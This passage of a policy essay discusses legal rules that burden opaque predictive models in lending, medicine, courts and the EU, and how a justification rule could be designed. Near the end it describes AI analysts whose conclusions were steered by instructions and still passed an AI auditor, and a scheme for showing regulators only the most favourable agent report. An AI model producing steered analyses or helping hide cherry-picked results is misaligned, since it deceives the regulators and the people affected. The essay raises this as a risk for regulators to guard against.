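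An early review of the system, which Certifico reproduces, shows that ECHA's committees recommended granting every application they had considered. They suggested extra conditions or monitoring for two-thirds of the uses, and review periods averaging 2.5 years shorter than applicants had proposed. Perhaps only companies with a strong case had applied, but the committees may also have been too lenient, since the lead chromates application was among those that won approval. ClientEarth's *Lead Chromate case and SEAC* (2021) acknowledges that the Commission made some improvements after the first judgment, such as asking for more plans to switch, but complains that it resisted further change after losing its appeal. The European Commission's *European Court of Justice judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025) explains that the EU's courts later annulled part of a chromium trioxide authorisation too.

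The system has also been slow. The European Commission (2019) called applications costly and burdensome and acknowledged significant delays in its decisions. A study for Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2021), concluded that authorisation generally achieved its aims but that its timelines needed improvement. Far more chromium(VI) applications than expected then overwhelmed ECHA's committees, according to Freyr Solutions, a compliance firm. Companies could often keep using the chemicals while they waited for decisions.

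In 2023 the European Commission decided that its approach to chromium(VI) substances was "no longer appropriate" and asked ECHA to prepare a restriction instead. Szombathy (2026) reports in *ECHA publishes opinion on chromium(VI) restriction proposal* that ECHA's committees support a restriction that would limit workers' exposure and emissions to the environment. Under a restriction, public authorities make the case for limits that apply to everyone, and a company that meets them does not have to prove that it has no alternative.

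If every bank, hospital and county had to justify its opaque models separately, regulators could face the same backlog. They could reduce it by ruling once on a common task, for example by publishing an interpretable model for pretrial risk and requiring applications only from agencies that want to use something else. They should also avoid copying the European rule that lets applicants keep using a substance until they get a decision, or at least set a time limit. Otherwise a deployer could keep using an unjustified model while its application waited in the backlog.

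### The stalled reform of REACH

The Commission announced a revision of REACH in 2020, partly to simplify authorisation, but has now shelved it. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's proposals, rejected a first version in September 2025, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). In April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the reform would not go ahead. Industry groups welcomed the decision and civil society groups opposed it, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026).

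The Commission now plans smaller changes, so the test in Article 60(4) remains in force. It plans to make them through comitology, a procedure in which it amends technical rules with a committee of member states. *Brussels prepares closed-door rewrite of EU chemical rules* (Weizman, 2026) describes this as a way to exclude the European Parliament.

Enforcement is a more immediate problem. Inspectors in 29 countries carried out 2,603 checks and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration, according to the Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026). The importers had not given the authorities the required evidence about those chemicals. Similarly, California's agencies at first reported that they had no high-risk automated systems. A regulator of opaque models would therefore need inspectors to look for deployers that never applied.

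## Which laws already put opaque models at a disadvantage?

Drug and chemical law are only analogies, but several laws already apply directly to predictive models. Many of these changed in 2025 and 2026, mostly in ways that favour deployers.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must state its principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't simply reply that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must describe the factors that actually counted, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. An applicant can sue a lender that breaks these rules.

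The official commentary on Regulation B suggests ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose which reasons to report. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. Suppose she gets 10 points for her credit history and 25 for her income, and people who barely passed average 30 on both. The lender would list her credit history first, because it is 20 points short and her income is only 5 short. The lender may instead compare her with all applicants, which could change the order. It therefore has some of the discretion over explanations that Bordt and colleagues warned about.

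These rules cover every kind of model, but they are much easier to follow with an interpretable one. The reasons for a point score come straight from the arithmetic, whereas a lender with a neural network needs a post-hoc explanation that may be wrong. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders not to use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and it did not accept a lender's ignorance of its own model as a defence. It also warned that lenders must be able to check the accuracy of post-hoc explanations, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. Lenders who bought their model from someone else had the same duties, according to a summary on JD Supra.

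The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* shows. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025), the bureau reasoned that guidance is generally non-binding and creates no substantive rights. By that reasoning, the withdrawal didn't remove applicants' right to accurate reasons, which comes from the statute and Regulation B. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) notes that states and private plaintiffs can still bring cases. But federal examiners are now less likely to ask a lender with a black-box model how it knows its reasons are accurate.

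Even an accurate notice gives the applicant little information, because the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. Ana, the applicant with a bankruptcy, an overdue debt and a short credit history, would learn that the bankruptcy and the debt were the main reasons, but not that paying off the debt would leave her score unchanged.

### Clinical software that doctors can check

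The clearest legal reward for interpretability is in American medical device law. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
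3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Developers can sell exempt software without going through device regulation. If a doctor can't review the basis for the software's recommendations, it is a device, and the developer may need the FDA's permission to sell it. Developers of moderate-risk devices usually get permission by showing that their product is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The law therefore allows tools that doctors can't check, but their developers may have to produce evidence that developers of checkable tools don't need.

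One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the patient's records. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and discloses its purpose, its intended users and a summary of its performance. The FDA still classifies it as a device because doctors can't tell which information in the record it considers, whether the developer tested it on separate data from a representative group of patients, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

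Another example is software that ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It counts as a device because it doesn't give doctors the full study reports or show which studies best match the patient. Even a simple search could fail the condition for these reasons, so the condition depends on what a doctor can check rather than on how complicated the software is.

The condition also doesn't strictly require an interpretable model. The FDA recommends that developers describe the method, data and test results in plain language, however complex or secret the software is, and it lists machine learning among the methods they might describe. It also says that a doctor benefits from seeing how the software applied its logic to the particular patient. A developer might try to qualify an opaque model by documenting it well and adding a post-hoc list of the most important variables.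 The guidance, which isn't binding, doesn't settle whether such a list would be enough if it didn't match the model's calculation.

In other cases, interpretability doesn't exempt software. Software that analyses scans is a device even if doctors can follow every step. A sepsis alarm is also a device, because the FDA thinks doctors are unlikely to have time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

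Under the exemption, the developer of a readable formula also doesn't have to prove to the FDA that it works. A justification rule should avoid this weakness. Congress did let the health secretary bring exempt software back under device regulation if it is reasonably likely to cause serious harm. A safer rule would require a basic test of every model, and more evidence when people can't check how the model works.

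### A right to an explanation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 22, an organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

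In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer someone a contract (Mondaq, *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*). A credit-scoring firm therefore can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by saying the bank made the decision.

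In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court explained what these firms owe people. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good.

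An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company had not explained enough. A second court, which had to enforce that decision, asked an expert what the company should disclose to the woman it had scored. The expert listed the woman's data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide other people's scores from the six months before and the six months after hers, so that the woman could check whether the company's account was accurate.

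The CJEU held that she has "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a form she can understand, even if the calculation is complex. But the court didn't adopt the expert's list as a minimum. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed account of every step doesn't meet the requirement, because she wouldn't understand it. For a credit profile, it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if the data about her had been different.

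The ruling disadvantages a company that can't explain its own model, and authorities can fine companies up to 4 percent of their worldwide turnover for breaching these rights. But it still leaves room for opaque models, because a company can rerun a neural network with different inputs to find true counterfactuals, then choose the one that suits it best. The words "actually applied" should at least rule out a surrogate that reaches the model's output in a different way.

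The court was stricter about secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, and the court found this incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see and can still withhold the formula.

Her case also shows that such a right can take years to enforce. More than five years after she won a final judgment, the courts were still deciding what explanation the company had to give her for a €10 phone contract.

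### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems. Annex III lists many of these systems by use, including credit scoring, hiring, public benefits, policing and the courts. The table shows the provisions that matter most for opacity, with the dates for Annex III systems.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
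| 13 | Developer | Make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Developer | Design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |
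| 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Assess the risks to people's fundamental rights before using the system | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to an affected person who asks | 2 August 2026 |

Most of these duties would have applied from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The amended *Article 113* sets the new date for the systems in Annex III. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that systems covered by the EU's product safety laws have a separate, later deadline.

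Article 86 is in another chapter, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the general application date didn't change, so the right to an explanation seems to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, has been postponed. A deployer could argue that until December 2027 there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover.

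Article 13 comes closest to a ban on opaque models, because a developer may not sell a high-risk system whose output deployers can't interpret. But "interpret" could mean only understanding what the output says, as when a probation officer knows that a COMPAS score of 8 ranks a person high among offenders but doesn't know why the person got it. A developer could argue that a good manual and a post-hoc explanation tool are enough, and for most systems in Annex III the developer assesses its own compliance. Under Article 27, a bank must describe the risks of its credit model and its plans for human oversight, but it doesn't have to compare the model with an interpretable one or explain why it chose an opaque one.

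Older systems may be exempt from these duties for years. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, if a developer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the December 2027 deadline, it can keep selling that type and model without additional obligations as long as the design stays the same. This gives developers a reason to launch an opaque system before the deadline and leave its design unchanged, even if they learn how to improve it.

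### What bank supervisors expect

American bank supervisors care about opaque models because a faulty model can lose a bank money. In 2011 they told banks how to develop, test and monitor their models, and called comparison with alternative theories and approaches a fundamental part of sound modelling. This came close to requiring banks to compare their models with alternatives, although the alternatives didn't have to be interpretable.

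The supervisors replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* lists comparing methods as only one of several tests a bank might run. Complex models are still at a disadvantage, because complexity raises a model's inherent risk and calls for more rigorous testing. Where a bank can't practically evaluate the theory behind a model, it may use interpretability measures or benchmark the model against others. A bank can therefore test one black box against another without ever trying an interpretable model. If a vendor keeps its code secret, the bank should still understand the model's design, data and performance.

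The guidance has little force. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the office that supervises national banks, says supervisors will not criticise a bank for not following the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The supervisors expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They left out generative AI and AI agents because these are new and changing quickly, so the guidance doesn't cover some of the most opaque models a bank could use. They plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of such models.

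The guidance's definition of a model gives simple methods a small advantage, because it excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A short list of lending rules that a manager wrote from experience would fall outside the guidance, but an equally short list that an algorithm learned from past loans would probably fall under it.

### Courts and public agencies

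People have also challenged governments' opaque models on constitutional grounds, with mixed results. In *State v. Loomis*, the judge mentioned Eric Loomis's high COMPAS risk scores when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose formula was secret.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed in 2016, partly because he could check his own answers and the public records that went into the score. It ruled that judges may consider COMPAS but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that they must give other reasons that support the sentence. Judges must also be warned, among other things, that the formula is secret, that the scores are based on group data, and that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates minority defendants as riskier than it should. The state never had to show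 why it needed a secret formula, which Garrett and Rudin's proposed presumption would require.

Houston's school district rated teachers with a secret statistical model that estimated how much each had improved pupils' test scores, and it could fire those with low ratings. In 2017, a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim proceed because they had no meaningful way to check that their ratings were correct. The judge thought the vendor could keep its trade secret, but the district might then have to stop using the ratings for employment decisions. The district settled and agreed not to fire teachers based on ratings that nobody could verify.

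The courts gave teachers' jobs more protection than a defendant's liberty. One difference between the cases is that the sentencing judge had other information about Loomis, whereas the ratings could largely decide a teacher's future. The Houston ruling is also only a district court's decision on whether the case should go to trial, so other courts don't have to follow it.

The Houston reasoning might still allow complex models. If an independent expert could rerun a neural network on a teacher's data and get the same rating, the teacher would know that the district had calculated it correctly, but not whether the calculation made sense.

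A Dutch court went further in 2020 when it ruled on SyRI, a system the government used to combine data from several agencies and flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. The government kept the risk model and indicators secret, so the court couldn't check how they worked. The court held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life because the system was not transparent and verifiable enough. In effect, the government carried the burden of proof and lost partly because it had withheld evidence.

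### How discrimination law compares models

A deployer can also break the law without intending to discriminate. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, which the US Supreme Court established for employment in 1971, a neutral practice may be unlawful if it harms a protected group disproportionately. Suppose a lender's model approves 60 percent of white applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants. A challenge would go through three steps:

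1. The challenger shows that the model causes the difference. She needs only the approval rates for this, so the lender gains little by keeping the formula secret.
2. The burden moves to the lender, which must show that the model serves a legitimate need. It produces tests showing that the model predicts who will repay.
3. The burden moves back to the challenger, who can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same need. For example, she might produce an equally accurate model that approves 60 percent of white applicants and 51 percent of Black applicants.

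This is the closest American law comes to the alternatives test in REACH, but here the challenger must prove that an alternative exists. To build one, she usually needs the lender's data, which she can get only after suing. If nobody has looked for a better model, the lender can keep using its current one.

In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black and colleagues propose adding to the lender's burden. The lender would have to show that it made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model before it started using its own. Their argument starts from the Rashomon effect. Equally accurate models often affect groups differently, so if a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with a smaller one almost always exists, but developers are unlikely to find it unless they look. Under the proposal, a lender that had not searched couldn't establish that it needed its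 model, even if the challenger had no alternative to offer. Black and colleagues also want regulators to require such a search when organisations build models for credit, housing and employment.

The same search could reveal an accurate interpretable model, since a developer who has trained hundreds of good models can compare their readability as well as their effects on different groups. But the law wouldn't require the developer to compare readability. The less discriminatory alternative may be just as opaque as the original, and a readable model with the same disparity doesn't help the challenger. Readability and lower disparity can even conflict, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed for very short rules.

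*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) argues that such an algorithm can't be defined by numbers alone, because a model that looks fairer and equally accurate on past data may not be so for new applicants. It concludes that courts would have to ask what is reasonable. It also identifies mathematical and computational limits on the search for such algorithms, but considers them weak. The paper refines the idea more than it rejects it, and Barocas is an author of both papers.

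Lenders object that an "equally accurate" model can still cost them money. On a loan book of $1 billion, a model that raises losses by a tenth of a percentage point costs $1 million, even if a test on past loans can't distinguish it from the original. The online lender Upstart and the law firm that monitored the fairness of its lending reached an impasse over an issue like this in 2024. A duty to search therefore needs a margin for the same reason a justification rule does.

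Other critics argue that choosing a model for its racial effects is itself racial discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed. Defenders of the search reply that a lender takes nothing away from anyone by comparing models before using any of them, and that the chosen model needn't use race. This distinction is sensible, but courts may not accept it.

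### Federal policy since 2025

The federal government has since largely abandoned disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop relying on it as far as the law allows. By spring 2026, the CFPB had told Congress it no longer used disparate impact to supervise lenders or enforce the law, and instead looked for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

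The bureau then amended Regulation B itself to state expressly, effective 21 July 2026, that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate impact claims. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims despite the rule. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out that courts may disagree with the bureau's reading of the Act. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders to keep testing for disparate impact because they can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations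 that included a claim that it had failed to test its AI lending model for unfair effects.

An applicant's protection now depends more on where she lives and what kind of loan she wants. If she is refused a mortgage, she can still bring a federal disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, but if she is refused a credit card, she would have to rely on state law or persuade a court that the bureau is wrong. Lenders that offer only credit cards and similar products therefore have less reason to search for a less discriminatory model, and a developer that doesn't search for one is less likely to come across an interpretable model.

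### Explanation, evidence or a reason

These rules impose different duties, and hardly any of them require an organisation to give a reason for using an opaque model.

| Rule | What it requires | What happens if the deployer or developer can't comply |
|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Explanation: the principal reasons for a refusal | The lender breaks the law and applicants can sue |
| US clinical software exemption | Explanation: a basis that a doctor can review | The software becomes a device, and the developer may need to prove that it works |
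| GDPR | Explanation: the procedure and principles actually applied | Authorities can order disclosure or impose a fine |
| AI Act | Both: explanations for deployers and affected people, and evidence about performance and risks | Authorities can impose fines or take the system off the market once the duties apply |
| US bank guidance | Evidence: tests that match the model's risk | Nothing directly, unless the bank's practices are unsafe |
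| US disparate impact law | Evidence: the model serves a legitimate need | The deployer may have to change or drop the model |

Companies must justify secrecy in one situation: when they withhold information as a trade secret under the GDPR, they must defend that choice before an authority or a court. The Houston and SyRI cases also make secrecy risky for public agencies. The clinical software exemption comes closest to making developers justify a model's complexity, but even there they can respond with evidence that the product works, without explaining why an interpretable version wouldn't be good enough.

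For example, a lender could adopt an opaque model because it slightly outperforms the explainable boosting machine on FICO's home-equity data. If the lender tested the model thoroughly and sent every refused applicant accurate reasons, it could comply with all of these laws without telling anyone why it needed an opaque model.

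## Who should carry the burden, and how could it be met?

A law that required someone to justify using an opaque model would have to say who. This is hard to settle when one organisation builds the model and another uses it. The table compares the developer, the deployer and a challenger (a person or group that objects to the model).

| | Developer | Deployer | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Knows the formula, the training data and the alternatives it tried | Little, if it bought the model | Almost none |
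| Knowledge of the setting | May never have seen local cases | Knows the local people and the use | Knows her own case |
| Power to choose an alternative | Can redesign the product | Can buy or build something else | None |
| Ability to pay | Can spread the cost over all its customers | Ranges from a large bank to a rural court | Usually low |
| Gain from the decision | Sales and licence fees | Cheaper or better decisions | A chance to reverse one decision |

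### Developer or deployer?

If the main problem is missing information, the developer should carry the burden. Only equivant, the developer of COMPAS, can say which simpler formulas it tried. A developer can also search for an interpretable model once for all its customers. If a thorough search costs $60,000 and a vendor sells its risk score to 300 counties, the search costs $200 per county. If every county ran its own search, together they would spend $18 million, mostly repeating the same work.

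But a developer can't meet the burden alone. It may have no data on the people a particular court deals with, and it doesn't decide whether the court uses the score to offer help or to deny bail. It also earns money from opacity, which gives it a reason to present its evidence selectively.

The deployer decides what to buy and how to use it, and it usually holds the records of earlier cases needed for a local test. A public agency also owes people the constitutional duties that Garrett and Rudin rely on, and it can't hand those duties to a vendor. But a deployer may lack the expertise to justify an opaque model. A county court with no statistician, for example, might only be able to repeat the vendor's marketing claims.

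The law could split the burden of proof between developer and deployer to use the strengths of each. The developer would carry the burden of production and have to provide its test results, a list of the interpretable models it tried, and enough access for an independent comparison. The deployer would carry the burden of persuasion and have to convince a regulator or court that its own use of the model is justified. If the developer withheld evidence, the deployer could not use the model. This rule would give deployers a reason to reject contracts that keep the evidence secret, though it may seem hard on them.

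Colorado has adopted something like the developer's half. Under a law signed in May 2026, developers of automated tools for decisions about matters such as health care, employment and housing must document the tools' intended uses, known limitations and types of training data for deployers. They must also provide monitoring instructions and notice of material updates, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). However, it replaces a stricter 2024 law and drops the requirement for impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Deployers will therefore receive evidence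 from developers, but the law no longer requires them to use it in a formal assessment.

### Should challengers have to prove their case?

In court, the person who complains usually has to prove the complaint, and there are good reasons to apply that rule here. Opacity alone may harm no one, and if deployers bore the burden, many with harmless models would have to do paperwork so that regulators could catch a few harmful ones. Favouring interpretable models could also make decisions worse. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) takes this objection seriously, but adds that researchers dispute how often interpretable models are less accurate.

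The main problem with this approach is that challengers need the deployer's data to build a rival model, as they do in discrimination cases. A refused applicant also stands to gain only one loan, even though a proper comparison would help everyone the lender refuses. She would therefore rarely bring a case, so opaque models would stay in use whether or not anyone needed them.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, instead expect the person affected to find errors in the decision about her, and developers and deciding authorities to show that the model is reliable, because ordinary people lack the expertise to do so. To help her, they would let her test a limited number of changes to her own file. Their argument is about reliability, but it also applies to opacity, because nobody can tell from a single refusal whether a clearer model would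 have worked just as well.

Challengers could still have a smaller role. If an outsider produces an interpretable model that performs nearly as well as the deployer's on shared data, the deployer should have to repeat its comparison. The outsider would not need to prove the whole case.

### Courts and hospitals that can't build models

A small organisation could avoid the burden by using a public interpretable model, such as the Public Safety Assessment worksheet. For counties that want an opaque model, a state office could run one comparison with an interpretable model on their pooled records, and each county would check only whether its own population is unusual.

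Small hospitals may soon be able to build their own comparators. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026), language models proposed yes/no rules for clinical checklists, and an ordinary program tested each rule on patient records. The language models received only summary statistics, which can still leak some information about patients. One checklist predicts death from cystic fibrosis using four items worth one point each, such as lung function at or below half the predicted level. It classifies patients with at least two points as high-risk.

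On eight hospital prediction tasks, the checklists had an average AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for decision trees and 0.72 for logistic regression. Eighteen clinicians compared some of the checklists with scores from an existing method, and overall 67 percent preferred the checklists and 6 percent the scores. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues don't expect checklists to beat black boxes consistently on accuracy, so a hospital that wanted an opaque model would still have to measure the difference.

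### A procedure for the deployer

Suppose a lender wants to use an opaque model for home-equity loans. It could try to meet its burden in eight steps:

1. State the decision and the loss from each kind of error. Say a default costs the lender $6,000. Refusing a good borrower costs the lender $2,000 in profit and costs her $4,000, because she has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. If the lender counts only its own losses, it should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 25 percent. If it counts hers as well, the cut-off is 50 percent.
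2. Name the people who must understand the model and what they must be able to do with it. For example, a refused applicant should be able to recalculate her score with help from a free adviser.
3. Choose several kinds of interpretable model that those people could use, such as point scores, small trees and GAMs, since Billa and colleagues found no consistent winner on yes/no questions.
4. Search for the best model of each kind with a stated effort, such as 200 settings per method and as much staff time as the opaque model received.
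5. Fix the measure of performance and the margin before testing.
6. Compare the models on recent local cases that played no part in building them.
7. Record the reasons for the choice, including which models failed and by how much.
8. Repeat the comparison on a schedule, and whenever the developer makes a major change. If the lender misses the date, its permission ends.

Stating the required search effort in advance makes it possible to meet the burden. A lender can prove that it carried out the specified search and found nothing good enough, but it can't prove that no good interpretable model exists, because there is always another one to try. The EU's top court likewise accepted negligible uncertainty in its lead chromates ruling, and Black and colleagues' proposal for discrimination law requires only a reasonable search.

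Researchers differ on which model to build first. Rudin and colleagues recommend measuring how well black boxes perform and then trying to match them with modern interpretable methods. *Epistemic Compression* (2026), which argues for simple models in high-stakes work, starts with a transparent model and then trains a complex one on the same data. Starting with the transparent model suits a justification rule better, because a lender that already has a working interpretable model may decide it doesn't need an opaque one.

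### Testing against a margin

Drug researchers use non-inferiority testing to show that one treatment is nearly as good as another. Suppose a new pill is easier to take than the old one, and doctors would accept a cure rate up to 5 percentage points lower. Researchers calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for the new pill's cure rate minus the old one's, using a method that captures the true difference in about 95 percent of repeated trials. The new pill passes if the whole interval lies above −5 points. Finding no statistically significant difference isn't enough, because a trial with few patients would seldom detect one.

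A non-inferiority trial can test whether a pill that is easier to take is at most slightly less effective than the standard treatment. An interpretable model is like the easier pill, so an ordinary non-inferiority test requires whoever recommends it to show that it is not worse than the opaque model by more than a set margin. A strict justification rule reverses this and requires the deployer to show that the opaque model outperforms the interpretable one by more than the margin.

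Say the lender's opaque model has an AUC of 0.804, the comparator has 0.800, and the margin is 0.01. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is 0.005. The 95 percent interval for the lead is

0.004 ± 1.96 × 0.005,

or about −0.006 to 0.014. The true lead could be above or below the margin. The table also shows what happens if a larger test halves the standard error.

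| Standard error | 95% interval for the lead | Can the deployer prove a lead above 0.01? | Can a challenger prove a lead below 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | −0.006 to 0.014 | No | No |
| 0.0025 | −0.001 to 0.009 | No | Yes |

With a standard error of 0.005, a lender that carries the burden of proof must give up the opaque model, but it may keep the model on the same evidence if the challenger carries the burden. With the smaller standard error, the challenger can prove that the model's lead is too small to matter, so the lender must give up the model in either case.

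With a standard error of 0.005, a deployer who bears the burden can win only if the measured lead is above about 0.020, and a challenger who bears it can win only if the lead is below about 0.0002. Between those values, whoever bears the burden loses. With a standard error of 0.0025, that range shrinks to between 0.005 and 0.015.

Halving the standard error of the difference between two AUCs takes four times as many test cases. Suppose half the borrowers default, both AUCs are near 0.80, and their sampling errors have a correlation of 0.9. The lender then needs about 1,600 cases for a standard error of 0.005 and 6,300 for 0.0025. A court with 400 cases a year would need almost 16 years to collect 6,300, so small courts would have to pool their records.

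Who carries the burden also affects how much evidence people collect. A lender that carries it and believes its model is much better has a reason to run a large test. If challengers carry the burden, the lender is safer with a small test that can't settle the question. This is a strong reason to put the burden on the organisation that holds the data.

### How large should the margin be?

A regulator can't choose a sensible margin without knowing what a gap in AUC means for people. Suppose half the lender's applicants would default, a wrong approval and a wrong refusal each cost $6,000, and the scores of defaulters and good borrowers follow bell curves of equal width. The lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 50 percent. A model with an AUC of 0.800 then makes about 2,759 wrong decisions per 10,000 applicants, and the opaque model, with an AUC of 0.804, makes about 2,725. The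 opaque model therefore avoids 34 wrong decisions, saving about $200,000, or $20 per applicant.

These assumptions are simple but fit FICO's data reasonably well. They imply that a model with an AUC of 0.80 is correct about 72.4 percent of the time. Rudin and colleagues measured 72.7 and 73.1 percent for two models with AUCs of 0.799 and 0.801.

People might also correct some of the comparator's mistakes. About half of its wrong decisions are refusals of good borrowers. If one in 40 of those borrowers got the refusal reversed because she could understand her score, the comparator would do as well as the opaque model. Even one in 40 may be optimistic, since many wrong predictions come from events nobody could have foreseen rather than from errors in the file.

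Under the same assumptions, a margin of 0.01 corresponds to about 85 wrong decisions per 10,000 applicants, or $50 per applicant. Setting the margin there means judging that letting applicants follow and contest decisions about them is worth up to $50 per applicant. This is a judgment about what society owes them, so a regulator should make it rather than the lender.

*Epistemic Compression* treats a lead of 0.05 as clinically significant when it compares black boxes with simple hospital scores. For the lender, a lead that large would prevent about 440 wrong decisions per 10,000. The best model beats the EBM on all eight yes/no tasks from TabArena described earlier, but by more than 0.01 on only three and never by as much as 0.05. The choice of margin could therefore decide most of these cases in advance.

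### Rigging the comparison

A deployer can weaken the comparator by using an old method, trying few settings, or giving the job to its least experienced analyst. AI agents make this easier to hide. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran AI analysts almost 5,000 times on three datasets, each with a fixed hypothesis. They told some analysts to be sceptical and others to look for support. The share that found support differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most eager instructions, depending on the dataset. The instructions influenced the conclusions even in analyses that an AI auditor had approved.

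Those analysts studied questions such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, so the experiment doesn't show how often deployers would rig a model comparison. But a lender could use the same method by asking many agents to confirm that no interpretable model works, then showing the regulator only the most convincing report.

A deployer can also choose a flattering measure. Rudin and colleagues describe a model for fertility treatment whose published AUC was inflated because the test included many obvious cases. Suppose two credit models have AUCs of 0.74 and 0.70 on difficult applications. If someone doubles the number of good borrowers in the test by adding people so safe that both models rank them correctly, the AUCs rise to 0.87 and 0.85. Both models look better and the gap between them halves, although neither model has changed. A vendor could do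 this to make a poor model look good, and an advocate of interpretability could do it to hide a real loss of accuracy.

Deployers could also avoid the burden by calling an unreadable model interpretable. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents design models for other AI agents to read. The researchers scored each model by giving a language model a printed description of it and asking questions, such as what the described model would predict for a certain input. The language model answered 71 percent of the questions correctly for one new design, against 69 percent for ordinary linear regression. Singh and colleagues say they designed these tools for agents, but a deployer could cite such a score even if no applicant could follow the model. Regulators should instead test models on the people named in the second step. They could give advisers a sample of files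 and count how many recalculate the scores correctly.

### Making cheating harder

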